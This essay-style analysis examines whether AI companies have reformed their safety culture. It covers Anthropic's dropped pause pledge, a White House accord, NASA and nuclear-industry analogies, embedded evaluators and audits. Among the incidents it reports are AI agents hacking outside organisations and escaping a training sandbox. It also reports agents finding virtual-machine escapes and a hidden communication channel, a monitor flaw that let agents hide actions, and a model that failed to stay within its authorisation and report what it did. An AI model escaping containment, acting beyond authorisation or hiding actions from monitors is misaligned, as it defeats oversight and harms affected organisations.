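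Anthropic's main justification for rolling back its safety pledge was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed governments for putting competitiveness ahead of safety. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays TIME's report, says that Amodei and the board approved the decision unanimously.

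### Was pausing ever part of Anthropic's character?

One could conclude that the promise never reflected a disposition to pause, since such a disposition has to survive the prospect of a costly pause and the promise did not. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in a post written in his own name, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way of meeting the required standards by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He had been pushing for the change for about a year. He also doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this, and says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims for such policies.

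Earlier revisions fit this reading. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

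Each change had a respectable reason. Rushing tests makes them worse, and Karnofsky considers complete protection against sophisticated insiders unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it didn't think the old rule required one. But when a company repeatedly finds good reasons to loosen a rule just as the rule becomes a burden, an outsider should suspect that the burden is part of the reason.

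Anthropic's defenders can answer that good judgement includes knowing when a rule has stopped serving its purpose. Karnofsky's best argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a ruinous pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were not dangerous and that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. If he is right, keeping the rule might have encouraged a different vice by making the company worse at recognising dangers.

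He also thinks a pause would have persuaded nobody. A company can go a long time without being able to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Nine months after applying the ASL-3 protections, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. A company that stopped work on such evidence might look alarmist. This is a fair point about public opinion but a weaker one about safety, because the old policy was designed for uncertainty and required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if the company could not show otherwise.

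Karnofsky complains that people came to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could always release the company from its policy, and outsiders who relied on the pledge had no say in changing it. Gilbert's two walkers cannot call off their joint walk unless both agree, but Anthropic owed the public at most an explanation, which it gave in detail before the rule had forced a pause.

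Williams and Freund cautiously favour the change. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer dropping it openly, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they also list promises Anthropic could still have made alone, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. These would have been a small burden and would not have let a rival overtake it. Competitors' behaviour explains why Anthropic gave up a demanding promise, but not why it didn't adopt more of these less demanding ones instead.

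Both readings can be right. Anthropic probably did improve its policy by dropping a promise to pause alone, since it was never going to keep it. But that also means pausing alone was not part of its character. A more modest habit of assessing its risks in public and explaining its decisions may be part of it. In a similar case, Kaeslin thinks a fixed procedure wouldn't make an open-minded group rigid, because the procedure only ensures that the group keeps looking for what it might have missed. Anthropic's regular risk reports could work in the same way. But the new policy leaves the company free to examine a danger carefully without stopping because of it.

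By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. At least one of those revisions tightened it by giving the trust its new powers over outside reviews. The strongest evidence of good judgement would be a revision that made the policy more burdensome for Anthropic when no rival was doing the same.

### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The companies later set deadlines for the auditors and committees. The accord doesn't require any company to delay a model.

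The accord's main advantage is that direct competitors signed it together. Anthropic had argued in February that it could not take some precautions unless others did too, and no company can now make that argument against hiring an auditor. An auditor could also check what outsiders have to take on trust, such as whether Anthropic lacks the "significant lead" that would oblige it to delay.

But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own policy can do little about a weak policy. If a company may rewrite its promises at any time, it can pass every audit by promising less. The committees' independence depends on who appoints them. At Meta, the committee is drawn from a board that Zuckerberg's votes elect, so the committee could embarrass him but hardly overrule him. And because the accord is voluntary, a company that left it would face bad publicity and perhaps an angry president,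 but no legal penalty. Strine doubts that self-regulation of this kind can last, since the companies with the fewest scruples gain the most from ignoring it. Legally required audits would avoid that weakness.

### Which of these devices have changed an expensive decision?

Anthropic's written policy has held the company to its commitments up to a point. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models nearly as hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The work involved many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Partners who offered the models on their own platforms had to use the same filters. When someone proposed an exemption, colleagues would point out that Anthropic would have to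 explain it in its next public report. Karnofsky is describing his own project, but his account is easier to believe because he also says he isn't sure the project was worth the effort.

Kaeslin would expect this of a commitment that has become a habit, and it delayed Anthropic and probably lost it some customers. But Anthropic could meet the goal without stopping anything. When following the same policy seemed likely to require a long pause, Anthropic changed the policy.

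The clearest case of a company giving up something it badly wanted involves officials it could not overrule. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Critics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal powers over charities and could have gone to court, examined the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. This was a significant concession, because some investors had wanted a simpler company. Unlike a safety policy, which Altman and his board could have rewritten quickly, charity law was outside their control.

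## Can a company be cured of a vice?

A vice is a lasting disposition, so a company is cured of it only when it has acquired a different disposition, one that holds when acting well is expensive, when new managers have taken over and when nobody outside is watching. Blocking a bad decision is not enough. The attorneys general who got OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control changed the company's plans, but not necessarily what its leaders wanted. Repairing the fault behind one accident is also a much smaller achievement than a cure, because a negligent company that mends a broken alarm may neglect the next one.

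A company might also stop at what Kaeslin calls self-control, where rules restrain people who would still like to launch early. Outsiders could accept this, but the company can relax the rules, and is most likely to do so after several years without incident, when the people who remember the accident have left.

### NASA between two disasters

After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the booster joint and set up a new safety office at its headquarters. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank soon after lift-off and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up on its way home 16 days later.

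The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, held that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Safety staff still depended for much of their funding on the programmes they were supposed to check. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing while Columbia was in orbit, and managers did not pursue the requests. The managers were also working towards a deadline of 19 February 2004 for a section of the space station, and NASA had sent round a screensaver that counted down to it. NASA had fixed the booster joint that failed on Challenger, but the board concluded that the agency had never fixed the institutional causes of that disaster.

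NASA's second attempt at reform seems to have gone deeper. In July 2005, on the first flight after Columbia, a large piece of foam came off Discovery's tank and missed the orbiter. NASA stopped flying for almost a year, whereas earlier managers had kept flying even after foam strikes. Before the next launch, the chief engineer and the head of safety formally recommended against flying. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, but openly and with reasons, including that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

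The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing one, but that does little to prove NASA had changed, because the shuttle also had a run of safe flights before Challenger. The year-long grounding after foam broke off Discovery's fuel tank in 2005 is better evidence, because NASA put off flights it wanted to make after an incident that had hurt nobody.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

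After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant, watch the crews work and grade what they find. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but chief executives have heard one another's grades at private meetings, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when setting premiums.

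Joseph Rees tells the early history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, which gave each of them a stake in how the worst one performed. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about its managers, and the top executives soon left. Rees takes this as evidence that peer pressure works much better when it is backed by a regulator that can close plants.

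American reactors did improve. They produced a little under 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, and unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from around seven a year per reactor to fewer than one. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because it covered every commercial plant and there was no uninspected group for comparison. The regulator also became stricter, operators gained experience, and a plant that runs steadily makes more money. Inspection did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

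AI companies share some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are few of them, their engineers could judge one another's work, and an incident at one company draws political scrutiny to all of them. But most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share better procedures without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. No American regulator has clear authority to close an unsafe AI laboratory the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close Peach Bottom. Reactors also change slowly enough for inspectors to learn what a well-run one looks like, whereas a frontier company may change its models and testing methods several times a year.

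### Pauses and a shelved model

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned training run on hold, and that tighter security brought significant costs and delays to its research. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. OpenAI lifted the hold on the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

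OpenAI paused training a second time after an agent escaped on 20 September from its "offline world", a collection of saved web pages it had built for its models to train in. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), teams of its own agents then attacked the training environment. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain the agents, and a hidden way for agents to communicate. OpenAI used these discoveries to strengthen its defences and resumed training on 1 October.

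OpenAI also reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This partly answers the worry that it would inform only large victims, though the number doesn't show how long each organisation waited to be told.

OpenAI gave up more when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Going nearly two months without the planned update at such a time was a real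 sacrifice. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI then held GPT-6.2 to the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed. It would help to have both models' results on the same tests of staying within authorisation, with a pass mark set before anyone had tested GPT-6.2.

After its models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic also halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It transferred about 150 engineers to help with the repairs. The transfer was an emergency measure if those engineers went back to building products afterwards, but a structural change if the company kept the posts and refilled them when people left.

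None of these pauses was meant to be permanent, so ending them did not break a promise. The procedures that followed could last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some of the wording is loose. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group and overseen by the Foundation's safety committee, which leaves open which decisions must be. The ban on live internet access during training will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI hasn't described those safeguards. The ban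 was still in place in December, but it will be a better test of the company in a year, when researchers may have a good commercial reason to want internet access back.

### Outsiders in the building

In September, Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Such access matters for judging a company's character because testing a finished model reveals little about the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that how a company supervises a model and reacts to worrying behaviour can matter as much as the model's tendencies. It also argues that testing just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

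OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, although the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs. The public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the removals.

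Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies had at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms. The two best-documented arrangements compare like this:

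| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, but OpenAI must confirm anything learned from staff unless Apollo can establish it independently |
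| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR may question them in public | For confidential information, not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain their effect |

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but says they do not meet Altman's pledge, and that seems right. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. These restrictions limit access to the evidence that would reveal most about OpenAI's ethos. A monitoring log records what an agent did, but to learn whether an engineer thought she could stop it, assessors would have to talk to her or read what her colleagues wrote when she tried.

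The assessments are also mostly about models. Apollo will ask whether training encourages models to work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that METR will study OpenAI's largest training run and its monitors, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. This work is useful, but OpenAI could pass all of these assessments and still have the culture that Robinson complained about.

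Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet the first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is a much better choice by Anthropic's standard, but funding remains a problem. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

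Even a fully independent evaluator can only report its findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if those findings carry little weight in decisions. When an evaluator first advises against a training run that a company badly wants, the company's response will be better evidence of its character than its access agreements.

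### Reform or a response to pressure?

OpenAI announced its four assessors on the day California sued it, and linked them to the White House accord. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. The timing may be a coincidence, since such contracts take weeks to negotiate and OpenAI had promised evaluators two months earlier, though that promise also came after a public scandal.

Good behaviour under scrutiny is weak evidence that a company has been cured, because an uncured company would probably behave well too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start with a 20 per cent chance that a company is cured. While everyone is watching, a cured company makes the safe but expensive choice 95 per cent of the time and an uncured one 90 per cent. Three such choices raise the chance that it is cured only to about 23 per cent. Now suppose that when nobody is watching, a cured company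 makes the safe choice 90 per cent of the time and an uncured one 50 per cent. Three safe choices in those conditions raise the chance from 20 per cent to about 59 per cent.

Almost everything the companies did between July and December 2026 belongs to the first kind. The early pause of OpenAI's long-horizon model comes closer to the second, because no outsider had complained. A decision to keep the expensive monitoring after the lawsuit and the press coverage have ended would also come closer.

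A reform that begins under pressure can become genuine. Aristotle held that people become honest by acting honestly, often at first because someone makes them. Nuclear utilities founded INPO because they feared losing their industry, but the improvement in how they ran their plants was still real. Whether a company's reform becomes genuine depends on whether it changes whom it promotes, who can stop a test and what new recruits learn while the pressure lasts, since those changes will remain after the fear has gone.

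### Making a company reform

The law could try to force such changes. In *Clockwork Corporations* (2018), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis argues that criminal punishment of a corporation should aim to reform its character. Fines do this badly, because managers may treat them as a business expense without changing the policies that led to the crime. He proposes that courts identify what in the corporation produced the offence and compel the corporation to fix it. His title alludes to *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state conditions a violent young man until he is incapable of violence. We object to that treatment because it violates his dignity as a person, but a corporation has no comparable claim to keep its bad character.

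Boeing shows how hard this is in practice. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the company agreed with American prosecutors in January 2021 to improve its compliance procedures, but the agreement did not require an independent monitor. Three years later a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024 the Justice Department told a court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design and enforce the compliance programme it had promised. Somebody with expertise and authority needs to check that a reform order has changed how people work, and even then it is harder for a judge to order a change in attitude than a change in procedure.

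California's lawsuit against OpenAI is civil, but part of it resembles what Diamantis proposes. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants monitoring and secure testing environments as well as civil penalties. If the state wins, those orders could make another escape less likely. But the remedy would be narrower than the accusation, because the attorney general blames an "internal culture" and better test environments would not change what OpenAI rewards.

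An audit could look at the culture as well. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company as a whole, including its governance records, how it makes safety decisions and what its staff say in interviews. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and look more broadly at company-wide risks. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level.

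The proposed audit schedule suits the study of character. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors would assess them in depth periodically. Automated checks would track the fast-changing software, and a serious incident would trigger a special review. Under the proposal, auditors would also disclose financial ties and wait before moving between an auditing firm and a company it audits, and a public-interest body would audit the auditors.

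All this was a proposal in January 2026, and a company could decline it. State legislation such as Illinois's SB 315 matters because a company cannot amend a statute on its own, as Anthropic could amend its pledge to pause. A legal duty to admit auditors would not cure a vice by itself, but it would keep outsiders checking the company after the public had lost interest, which is when NASA's first reforms decayed.

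Auditors and courts depend on employees who are willing to talk. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

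The protection has large gaps. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so an engineer worried about agents on an unauthorised message board might not qualify. The law doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people she may tell, although other laws may protect her if she reports a crime. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI denies. If companies are going to rely on embedded evaluators, it would make sense for the law to protect employees who speak to them.

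### Culture needs upkeep

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is sceptical of most of this. It draws on decades of research into disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal to argue that safety belongs to a whole system of people, incentives, organisations and machines. Accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. A company therefore can't buy safety as a product or finish becoming safe, because safety needs "continual effort and activity, management and repair".

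They criticise the AI industry for seeking technical fixes, and they count audits and documents that focus on the model among its "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". People perform such rituals without asking whether they make anyone safer. Much of what OpenAI reported in autumn 2026 was technical, such as tighter isolation, better monitors and agents that attack its own defences. These measures alone would not have helped the on-call staff who advised in June that a dangerous run did not need to stop.

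The criticism applies less to Brundage and colleagues, who reject model-only audits for much the same reason and warn against box-ticking. It is also weaker than it may seem, because technical fixes can work. NASA's redesigned joint did, and cutting a training cluster off from the internet protects hospitals and governments whatever the engineers' attitudes are. Technical barriers give a company time to make slower changes, as long as managers don't mistake the barriers for those changes.

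Kroll and colleagues think organisations can become safer, though never completely safe. They recommend senior posts for safety staff, critical self-examination after near misses, and real rewards for "curmudgeons", the people who habitually find fault with a plan. A company could start by searching its records for everyone who asked for a delay in the past two years, including those whose fears did not come true, and counting how many it has promoted.
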